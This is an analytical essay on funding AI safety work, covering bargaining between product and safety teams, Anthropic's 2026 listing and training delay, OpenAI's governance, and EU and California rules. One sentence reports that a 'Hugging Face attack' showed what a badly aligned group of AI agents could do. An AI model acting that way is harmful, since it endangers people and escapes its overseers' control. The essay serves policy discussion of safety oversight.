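In 1950 the mathematician John Nash asked what deal two rational negotiators would reach if each knew what the other wanted. Suppose a deal is worth *u*<sub>1</sub> to one side and *u*<sub>2</sub> to the other, and they would get *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> if the talks failed. Nash set four conditions for a reasonable outcome:

- No other possible deal would make one side better off without hurting the other.
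- If the two sides are in identical positions, they get the same.
- The outcome doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains.
- Removing deals they would not have chosen anyway doesn't change their choice.

Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four. The negotiators choose the deal that maximises

(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)(*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>),

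which is one side's gain over its fallback multiplied by the other's. If they can also transfer value to each other one for one, they split the total gain equally.

Suppose a company has finished a model but can't release it until the safety team completes its checks. The checks take four weeks with 5% of the company's compute, or two weeks with 10%. If each week of delay costs the product team $5 million in lost sales, the slower checks cost it $20 million and the faster ones $10 million. The product team should give up the extra compute if doing so costs it less than the $10 million it would save.

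Faster checks may take less from the product team than it first appears. Running them on 10% of compute for two weeks uses the same total as 5% for four weeks. The product team loses an extra 5% for the first two weeks and gets 5% back for the next two, so the disruption is its main loss. Real checks don't always speed up this neatly, though, because extra chips don't help a person read the results faster.

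If the disruption is a loss of 4 units, the fast checks leave the product team 6 units better off. If the safety team doesn't mind which schedule it follows, Nash's solution splits those 6 units equally, so the product team gives up the compute and also provides something worth 3 units, such as GPU-hours for alignment research. The safety team should get those hours before it signs the approval.

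All this assumes that the gate is firm. Suppose instead that, if the two teams don't reach a deal, the chief executive will waive the checks with probability *q* and let the product team release the model at once. The product team's expected cost without a deal falls from 20 to 20(1 − *q*). With a deal, it still pays 10 for the two-week delay plus the cost *c* of the extra compute. Without any payment from the safety team, it will agree only if

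*c* < 10 − 20*q*.

At a 50% chance of a waiver, the product team won't agree to the fast checks even if the compute is free.

The safety team's position gets worse as well, since it may lose the checks. Suppose it values completing them at 30 units and the chance of a waiver is 20%. The product team then expects to lose 16 units without a deal and 14 with one, a gain of 2. The safety team expects 24 without a deal and 30 with one, a gain of 6. To split the total gain of 8 equally, the safety team has to give the product team 2 units. The table shows how the bargain shifts, and the extra compute is again assumed to cost 4 units in the last column.

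| Chance of a waiver | Most the product team will give up without a payment | Payment in Nash's solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Product team pays 3 |
| 20% | 6 | Safety team pays 2 |
| 50% | 0 | Safety team pays 9.5 |

Few safety teams have 9.5 units of any resource to give up, so they would probably have to narrow the checks instead, which defeats the purpose. It's therefore worth making waivers rare before negotiating over compute.

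Making waivers burdensome also works. If the product team loses *w* units by using one, its expected loss without a deal is 20(1 − *q*) + *qw*. When *w* is 20, the expected loss is 20 whatever the chance of a waiver, so the gate is as effective as a firm one. A company could raise *w* by requiring the head of product to sign a written request to the board, or by disclosing each waiver when it releases the model. At OpenAI, oversight by the board's committee raises *w* only if the committee asks difficult questions.

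Nash also assumed that negotiators know how much each side stands to lose, but the product team has a reason to give different estimates to different people. It will want to tell the safety team that a week's delay would do little harm, so that it can give up less compute in exchange for shorter checks, and tell the chief executive that the same delay would do a lot of harm, so that it can get a waiver. The safety team should ask for the estimate in writing, with a copy to the chief executive, before either conversation begins.

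## Reconciling safety spending with investors' claims

When a product team estimates how much money a delay will lose, the company's owners ultimately bear the loss it expects. Investors rarely have a say in how many GPU-hours a safety team gets, but they can choose directors, withhold new money, sell their shares or sue. Anthropic had to take those powers into account in November 2026, when it went public and, eleven days after its shares began trading, announced a delay to its next big training run.

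### What investors can do

Under Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, the board of directors runs the business. Shareholders vote on directors and a few large matters such as mergers, but not on budgets, so an investor who thinks a safety budget is too big has to persuade the directors or replace them. Large private investors often negotiate a board seat, which lets them hear about a safety-related delay early and argue against it. But even the directors an investor chose owe their duties to the whole company.

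A company that is running out of cash has more to fear from investors who skip the next funding round. Anthropic isn't running out of cash. By 30 June 2026 it had raised $141.1 billion and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's prospectus. But it had also committed roughly $800 billion to compute, so it will need either far more revenue or more money from investors.

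A falling share price makes a company's next fundraising more expensive, even though it takes no money from the company directly. To raise $20 billion at $122 a share, a company has to issue about 164 million new shares. At $83 it has to issue about 241 million, which leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the business. A lower price also reduces the pay of staff who hold shares.

Lawsuits can encourage or discourage safety spending. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), Delaware's Court of Chancery ruled that the controlling owners of Craigslist couldn't use a takeover defence to keep the website a community service at other shareholders' expense. That ruling doesn't forbid safety spending. Courts rarely second-guess informed directors who can explain how an expense helps the company in the long run, and directors can easily explain that safety spending helps the company avoid a disaster.

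Shareholders can also sue over too little safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, to proceed after contaminated products killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system for overseeing food safety, the company's most important risk. Such suits usually fail, because the plaintiff has to show bad faith. But directors who never ask for a report on their models' dangers are probably in a worse legal position than directors who receive a worrying one, and a safety lead can say so when asking for time on the board's agenda.

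### What public benefit status changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and the public benefit named in its charter. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports Anthropic has warned that its public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to shareholders. A shareholder who sued over a delay would therefore have to show more than lost money.

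The status protects the directors' freedom to choose safety, but it doesn't protect a safety budget. The law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get. A board that gave safety 1% of the company's compute could satisfy the law as easily as one that gave it 30%, as long as the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that a sensible person could approve.

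Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and at a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million bought about 18,800 shares, so many funds would qualify. But shareholders also gain the most when a board favours profit.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation could make some investors discount the stock. If so, Anthropic's public purpose would cost it money, because it would raise less per share. The lower price would also compensate buyers in advance, which would weaken any later complaint that a delay had unfairly cost them money.

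### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's crisis in November 2023 tested whether a board could exercise its legal authority when investors and staff opposed it. A nonprofit controlled the company at the time, and outside investors had no seats on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had advised them in its documents to think of their money as something like a donation. On 17 November, four of the six directors used their legal power to dismiss Altman as chief executive, saying he hadn't been consistently candid with them.

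Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no vote. But it offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Many also had money at stake. OpenAI was preparing to let staff sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and a mass departure would probably have ended that sale. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

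Microsoft's offer had given the staff an excellent fallback. If the directors had held out, they would have been left with a company with hardly any employees, and the research would have continued at Microsoft, where they had no authority.

The staff acted for reasons besides money. Many were loyal to Altman, and the board had explained itself very badly. A law firm's review later concluded that the board hadn't dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the crisis is weak evidence of how investors would react to a safety budget. A board that gave a specific safety reason, and had persuaded senior researchers beforehand, might have done better.

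OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. Its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove the operating company's directors and received about 26% of the shares, while Microsoft held about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had reviewed the plan and obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. A safety and security committee of the foundation's board can stop a release.

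On paper, that is a stronger rule than ordinary public benefit status, because it excludes investors' interests from one class of decisions. But most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would largely be overruling themselves. The foundation's wealth was also almost entirely in OpenAI shares, so a costly delay would shrink its charitable budget. The reorganisation did not remove the conditions behind the events of 2023, since staff still own shares and rivals can still offer them jobs.

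OpenAI doesn't yet have public shareholders. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Altman has signalled that it won't go ahead amid mounting safety risks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Soon after Altman's return, Kantrowitz (2023) asked in *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity (And Its Own Untraditional Board)* whether anyone could trust Anthropic's own unusual structure. Anthropic had created its Long-Term Benefit Trust that year to choose most of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Before the 2026 listing, Anthropic added Founder LLC, a company through which its seven co-founders vote together.

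| Class of share | Holder | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, staff | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | Almost none | Yes |

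A majority of the founders directs the Class F share, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* explains. While all seven founders remain, any four of them can outvote all other shareholders on general matters. An activist fund that wanted a smaller or bigger safety budget couldn't win such a vote without a majority of the founders.

The Trust is a separate check on the founders, but a slow one. It can't dismiss the chief executive or grant anyone GPU-hours, so it would have to replace directors and rely on the new ones to act. The founders and employees together can also overrule it, according to thezvi, who thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A safety lead may get further with the board's safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former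 White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Narasimhan, at least, comes from an industry where companies routinely wait for safety trials before selling a drug.

The structure protects the founders from being outvoted, but they too can be tempted by a higher share price. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts Amodei's holding after the offering at about 237 million shares, including options. When the price rose by $14.57 on 30 November, that holding gained nearly $3.5 billion on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens the personal motive but doesn't remove it, since a higher price also gives them more to donate.

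### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Reuters reported on a copy in late September, and Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 were about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which had gone public in June, spent 38 pages on risks.

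*Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company told investors in the draft that safety work was "resource-intensive", had unclear returns, and competed with compute and expensive staff for limited funds. The company also said that new models drive usage and revenue, and that frequent, overlapping releases are "inherent to remaining at the frontier of AI development". Readers could infer from the two passages that delaying a release for safety reasons would cost money, but not how much.

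Anthropic also promised very little about results in its public filing, stating that "we cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose" (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, cites a more specific disclosure in the risk factors. Anthropic said it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights from theft. It also warned in the filing that safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors and reduce revenue.

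A finance officer can't honestly cite Anthropic's net loss as proof that there is no money for safety. The company lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. But $72.4 billion of that loss came from revaluing convertible notes, a form of borrowing that turns into shares, and their value rose because the company's did. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used, according to thezvi. The rough estimate of $360 million for safety compute in the same half-year equals about 2% of revenue.

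These disclosures matter because people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the prospectus contains a material falsehood or a misleading omission. The State of AI observes that talk of existential risk had done Anthropic little harm for five years and had helped it stand out from rivals, whereas a company can be held legally liable for what it states in a risk factor. An investor who read about the delay in October would struggle to claim in December that the company had hidden it.

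The same liability can help a safety team hold its employer to a plan. A company would risk a lawsuit if it told investors it would run certain tests after it had already decided to cut them. General statements don't carry that risk. For example, Anthropic's belief that "the market will reward" trustworthy AI is an opinion that would be hard to prove false.

### The listing and the delay

Anthropic raised about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began on 19 November. On 30 November, Amodei announced in an essay that the company had postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to a higher standard of safety and not to any incident.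 He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, gives the fullest account of what the company planned to do with the time:

- It had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including senior team leaders.
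- It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and planned to move more research into similar environments.
- It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and was replacing some outside software with its own.
- It would check whether major new training methods were safe and easy to monitor before using them.
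- For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research into making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work could use it as soon as the company had cleared it for internal use.

Anthropic had also held back general release of some new models while it improved its misuse detection. It had delayed full internal use of one advanced model to test it further, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

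The staff transfer is probably the most valuable item for the safety teams. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the 100 people being transferred are roughly 2% of the company. Even if Anthropic already had three times as many safety staff as Glass.ai's disputed count of 119, another 100 would increase their number by more than a quarter. Anthropic hasn't said how long the transferred staff will stay or how many are going to security, so alignment research could gain a lot or almost nothing.

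The 14-day wait delays research less than it seems to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose a new model makes them 20% faster. In 14 days with the old one, they do work that would take 11.7 days with the new one, so the rule sets them back about 2.3 days per model. The delay will grow if each new model speeds up research more than the last. thezvi reads the prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of Anthropic's business plan, so even a small restriction on that work affects something investors had paid for.

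The effect of losing six weeks is harder to judge. Amodei called the loss substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR had also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 equals about twelve weeks of progress in 2025, though Anthropic's smaller-scale research should recover some of it.

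A company can also use its lead only once. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to build the most capable AI it can still control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects the lead at that point to be less than a month. If so, a six-week delay now may leave no time for a later pause, although the security and alignment work done in those weeks could make that pause less necessary.

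### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on the day of the announcement, but one day's price is not enough evidence that investors like safety.

AI shares were already recovering from a sell-off. Anthropic had fallen 26.5% in its first four days, according to finanzen.at's *Why Anthropic Stock Is Up Today* (2026), and had then gained almost 11% on the Friday before the essay appeared. On the Monday, the Nasdaq Composite index rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). If Anthropic's shares normally moved three times as far as the index, the wider market would account for about 4.4 percentage points of their 15.86% rise and leave 11.5 unexplained. That is a large gain, but the shares had risen about as much on Friday without any essay.

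MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at Monday's close, according to Tech Trenches. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the delay. If the October prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, much of the news was already public.

Even if the essay caused the rise, investors might have had different reasons for it. They might have thought the delay made a disaster less likely, expected the legislation Amodei proposed to hold back competitors, or been relieved because they had feared a longer delay. Economists usually estimate the effect of an announcement by comparing a stock's return that day with its normal behaviour over many months, but Anthropic had traded for only seven days.

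Anthropic's shares reached a record $122.18 on 3 December, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. A safety lead at another company can fairly tell a nervous finance chief that a six-week delay didn't prevent that, but it would be wrong to promise that another delay will raise the share price.

### Making the case to investors

The most familiar argument is that safety spending avoids bigger losses later. If a delay costs *C* and an accident would cost the company *L*, the delay pays for itself when it lowers the probability of the accident by more than *C*/*L*. For example, if a delay costs $2 billion and a serious accident would reduce the value of a $1.3 trillion company by 10%, the delay needs to lower the probability by only about 1.5 percentage points. Meta is a recent example of the cost of waiting. The Straits Times reports that it agreed in August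 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings.

But part of that risk is beyond any one company's control. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An investor could reasonably ask why Anthropic should fund safety work when a less careful rival may cause the backlash anyway.

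Index funds should see this differently, because they own shares in many AI companies and in the businesses that an accident would damage. A delay that costs Anthropic $2 billion but spares the rest of their portfolio $3 billion leaves them better off. That argument carries little legal weight at an ordinary company. In 2024 the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit in which a Meta shareholder, James McRitchie, argued that directors should protect diversified investors' whole portfolios. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more room to consider harm elsewhere, but at Anthropic the funds that might want them to do so can't outvote the founders.

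Another argument for safety spending is that customers pay for models they can trust. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reported that Amodei has said businesses want models they can easily control and understand. Anthropic's revenue growth is compatible with this, though customers may simply have liked its coding tools. Like the argument that safety work improves the product, this one gives little reason to fund checks that customers never see.

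Finally, a company can warn investors before they buy. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares after reading that it might delay models for safety has accepted that risk and has less standing to object than an early investor who heard only about growth. This is a good reason to raise a large safety budget before a funding round instead of after it. But the warning only addresses objections from shareholders. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that nobody asked the people who would share the danger without owning the stock.

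Anthropic also limited what the delay would cost its owners, whether or not it had them in mind. It gave a minimum length and a month for review, so analysts could include the delay in their forecasts. It continued smaller-scale research and kept selling its existing models, including Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The delay did little harm to current revenue because the postponed model wouldn't have earned anything for months.

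Those concessions reduce safety, because research that continues during a delay keeps producing the advances that the delay was supposed to give people time to prepare for. The delay also mostly affected a future product, so it is little evidence of what Anthropic would do if safety required it to withdraw a model that earned billions of dollars a quarter.

### Publicity and rivals

Well before the listing, critics had accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous, as Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted in June. Tech Trenches applies the charge to the delay. What investors had treated as a risk in October became evidence of leadership in November. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and the company alone decides when its safety work is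 good enough.

The newsletter's author still believes that Anthropic did move some resources, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. If more than 100 engineers have moved to safety projects, those projects benefit even if Amodei wanted publicity. His motive matters more for how long the engineers stay, since a budget that exists for publicity is likely to shrink when people stop paying attention.

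The other accusation is that Anthropic wants to shut out competitors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said after the November essay that Anthropic was lobbying for rules that would apply to any model trained with 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Leading models use about 100 times as many, according to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, so Sacks argued that the rules would catch small companies that merely adapt an open model. He had accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture a year earlier, and Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that the company's leaders "aren't faking it" and that the two sides disagree about the nature of the technology.

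Even a sincere proposal can burden small rivals more than large ones, so sincerity doesn't answer the objection to the threshold. Lawmakers could address that objection by raising the threshold close to the level of the leading models. But the accusation is much more plausible for the proposed law than for the delay, because a company that postpones its own training run while its competitors continue gives them six weeks to catch up.

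## Using regulators, suppliers and government customers

Nothing obliged Anthropic's rivals to match its delay. A legal duty on every leading company would remove much of the disadvantage of slowing down. It would also help safety teams inside each company, because a finance chief who could refuse a colleague's request would still have to fund what the law requires. However, regulators, suppliers and government customers each want particular kinds of spending, and some of them want less caution.

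### Why a common rule helps

Suppose two rival companies are each deciding whether to spend $40 million on longer tests that make an accident less likely. The public would blame the whole industry for an accident, so one company's tests are worth $30 million to each of them. A company that tests alone therefore loses $10 million. If both test, each pays $40 million and gains $60 million, so each ends up $20 million better off. But whatever its rival does, each company is $10 million better off if it skips its own tests. Its executives can therefore sincerely support a law that requires the tests while refusing to run them alone.

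The penalty must also outweigh the $10 million saving. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $30 billion, that is $900 million, so a little over a 1% chance of paying it would be enough. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the maximum is $1 million per violation, so even a certain fine for one violation wouldn't change the decision.

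A legal duty also makes it harder to waive a release check. In the earlier example of a bargain between a product team and a safety team, a waiver had to cost the product team $20 million before the check was as good as a firm one. A single SB 53 fine would be a twentieth of that. The law probably has more influence through the company's lawyers, who have to stand behind its public statements and will want the tests done first.

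### The EU code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Developers can sign it or show compliance by other means (ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta declined.

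Under Measure 8.2 of the code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the people responsible for systemic risk should receive "appropriate human, financial and computational resources as well as access to information" (the wording is a paraphrase from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance*, 2025). Few other official texts list compute among the resources a safety team should receive. The measure also makes the company's management body responsible for overseeing the allocation, so a team with too few resources can take its complaint above the research director.

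The measure doesn't set an amount. The "appropriate" amount depends on the risks that a company's models pose, so a team has to supply its own figures, and a costed task list is a good way to do this. If the company's risk assessment lists five dangers and the team has enough GPU-hours to test for three, management has to explain why testing for only three is appropriate.

Two other measures in the code help. Under Measure 8.1, companies define and document who is responsible for each part of managing systemic risk, which gives a safety team an official list of the people entitled to resources. Under Measure 4.2, they decide whether to go ahead with developing or releasing a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. The code separately covers resources for evaluation teams, including compute for long test runs and reruns. METR's (2025) template for companies that want to comply has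 a separate heading for "Adequate model evaluation resources".

The duties in the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's power to demand information, inspect models or order recalls was due to begin a year later. The Commission does not yet seem to have publicly penalised a company for giving its safety staff too few resources, so nobody knows how it would interpret "appropriate".

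### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*. Large developers are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as milder than SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024.

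The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), doesn't require any particular amount of money, staff or compute. The closest it comes is requiring a company to describe the "internal governance practices" that ensure it carries out its framework. The framework must also cover how the company protects unreleased weights and how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally. A security team can cite the requirement on weights, and a team that monitors internal agents can cite the one on internal use.

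Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law, SB 53, "a foundational but limited regulatory regime" and questions whether a law based on disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk. SB 53's strength as a budgeting tool, though, is that a company breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework. If the framework commits the company to monitoring all training runs that use tools, the company has to find the compute to do so.

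Companies know this, so they have a reason to promise less in the document that the law covers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets SB 53 and the EU code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for its internal practices, some of which OpenAI (2026) says "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi takes this as evidence that Anthropic will have one document for the law and another "for real". A less cynical explanation is that a company can improve an internal policy more easily if a wording mistake won't break the law. Either way, a safety team should check which document contains the promise it wants to rely on.

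In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and better cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had just started paying for both. A rival that didn't monitor its models could run 20% more inference on the same chips, and the amendment would remove that advantage. For the rival's safety team, monitoring would become a legal requirement on its own company rather than just something OpenAI does.

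### The attorneys general's terms for OpenAI

In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set terms for OpenAI's restructuring. These terms bind only OpenAI, but they govern its decisions more closely than either of the other texts does. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning to preserve OpenAI's charitable mission, counts 20 concessions and considers the most important to be the rule that safety and security decisions must be based only on the mission.

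The safety and security committee of OpenAI's nonprofit can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. It can also review how OpenAI develops and deploys models and require measures to reduce a danger. The committee's chair can't sit on the operating company's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI had a year, until 28 October 2026, to have at least two nonprofit directors, including the chair, who were not also directors of the operating company. The attorneys general also obtained advance notice of important governance changes and regular meetings with the nonprofit's board and senior staff.

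These terms don't fix an amount for safety either. The committee could still make resources a condition of its consent, for example by refusing to approve a model's release until testers had used it for 20 working days. Its power is weaker between releases. If OpenAI halved its alignment research during a quarter with no releases, the committee would have no launch to block. To restore the research, it would have to require it as a way of reducing some identified danger.

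If dividing up compute counts as a "safety and security decision", OpenAI's directors can't consider what shareholders would gain by giving the chips to a product team. They can if OpenAI treats it as an ordinary business decision. A safety lead who wants the stricter rule to apply should frame the request to the committee as a choice about a particular danger and set out the consequences of refusal in writing.

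The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a Delaware statement set out the terms, which Not For Private Gain still treated as current obligations in September 2026. Its earlier *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on OpenAI's original plan, but still contrary to the charity's purpose. Other critics doubted that the nonprofit would be independent enough to use its powers. OpenAI didn't answer a reporter's questions about this, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

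### What these texts would pay for

The research division that needs 142,800 GPU-hours can mark which items in its request an outside duty supports. The 12,000 hours for testing new models have the best support, because both the EU code and SB 53 depend on risk assessments, which require testing. The 60,000 hours for monitoring have some support, mainly from the rules on internal use and serious incidents, but neither text specifies how much of its activity a company must monitor. None of the texts clearly requires the 60,000 hours of alignment experiments.

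A research director who funded only the tests and their share of reruns would approve 13,800 hours, less than a tenth of the request. The main danger of relying on the law is that finance officers start to ask what the legal minimum is and then budget only that. It's safer to make a legal argument for the tests and a separate argument for the experiments. If the team claims that the law requires everything, a company lawyer can easily disprove it, which will weaken the team's other arguments too.

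Compliance work also takes staff away from research. If four members of a 20-person safety team write reports for regulators, the team loses a fifth of its research staff while its headcount stays the same. A budget request should list compliance work separately and ask the legal department to pay for it.

### Why company leaders asked for binding rules

In 2025, Anthropic supported transparency laws such as SB 53. By June 2026 it wanted stricter regulation, and Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the evidence of danger had become clear enough to justify rules like those for aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified third parties would test the largest models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. Developers would also have to protect their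 weights and report serious incidents.

Amodei conceded that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers while creating pointless paperwork. He argues for acting now because people can observe some of the dangers. By the same argument, testing and security are better targets for regulation than alignment research, because a regulator can check whether a company ran a test much more easily than whether an experiment was worth doing.

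In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) added a plan for slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a badly aligned group of agents could do. He asked companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek similar agreements with China. He wrote that some of this would be "legally challenging" without government support. Competition law is presumably part of the problem, since US courts are suspicious of agreements between rivals to restrict what they sell, whatever the motive. A government rule would let companies slow down together without making a private deal.

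The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman said publicly that he agreed about pacing. Pachocki (2026) had already made a similar argument in *An Alien Mind*, writing that policies such as the Preparedness Framework should become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common in the meantime.

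Pachocki's essay also describes the competitive pressure that a common rule is meant to remove. OpenAI directs its research toward AI that improves itself because he believes that is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that this doesn't mean the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research. A safety team can't resolve that conflict by asking OpenAI for more chips, because the pressure comes from outside the company. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta's acceleration.

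By November, Amodei had turned the plan into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Pacing would do the most for safety budgets. According to the Associated Press, it would block models above certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". Capability researchers who wanted to train the next model would need the safety work finished first, so they would have a reason to help pay for it. Pachocki's safety bars would work the same way.

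Neither of them proposed a number for safety's share of compute. The AI Futures Project suggested a minimum of 25%, but a company can meet a fixed share by relabelling projects. A rule based on results avoids this problem if the company can pass the test only by making its model safer, though such a test is hard to design. Zvi supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to write the requirement so that a determined company couldn't game it.

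Amodei also opposed protecting companies from lawsuits just because they had complied with the rules. Such protection could encourage companies to budget only for the legal minimum. Without it, a company that meets the minimum still faces legal risk if a court can ask whether it took reasonable care, so its safety team can argue for funding tests beyond the minimum.

### Objections from rivals and Washington

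In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected critics of Amodei's June proposal to say that strict rules would lock in Anthropic's dominance. In August, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

Kahn's reply doesn't address who would bear the cost. Suppose a compliant monitoring system costs $50 million to build, whatever the size of the company. That is 0.5% of a $10 billion research budget and 10% of a $500 million one. Both companies might become safer, but the smaller one would lose a much larger share of its research budget. SB 53's revenue threshold reduces this problem by exempting small developers from its heaviest duties. A government could also pay for testing tools that any company could use.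 A safety team at a large company should expect to be accused of favoring rules that hurt smaller rivals, and its best answer is to support rules that cost its employer more than they cost those rivals.

The Trump administration has a different objection, that slowing down could lose the race with China. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the president's answer to the September essay, "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". So both governments whose cooperation the plan needs rejected it at first.

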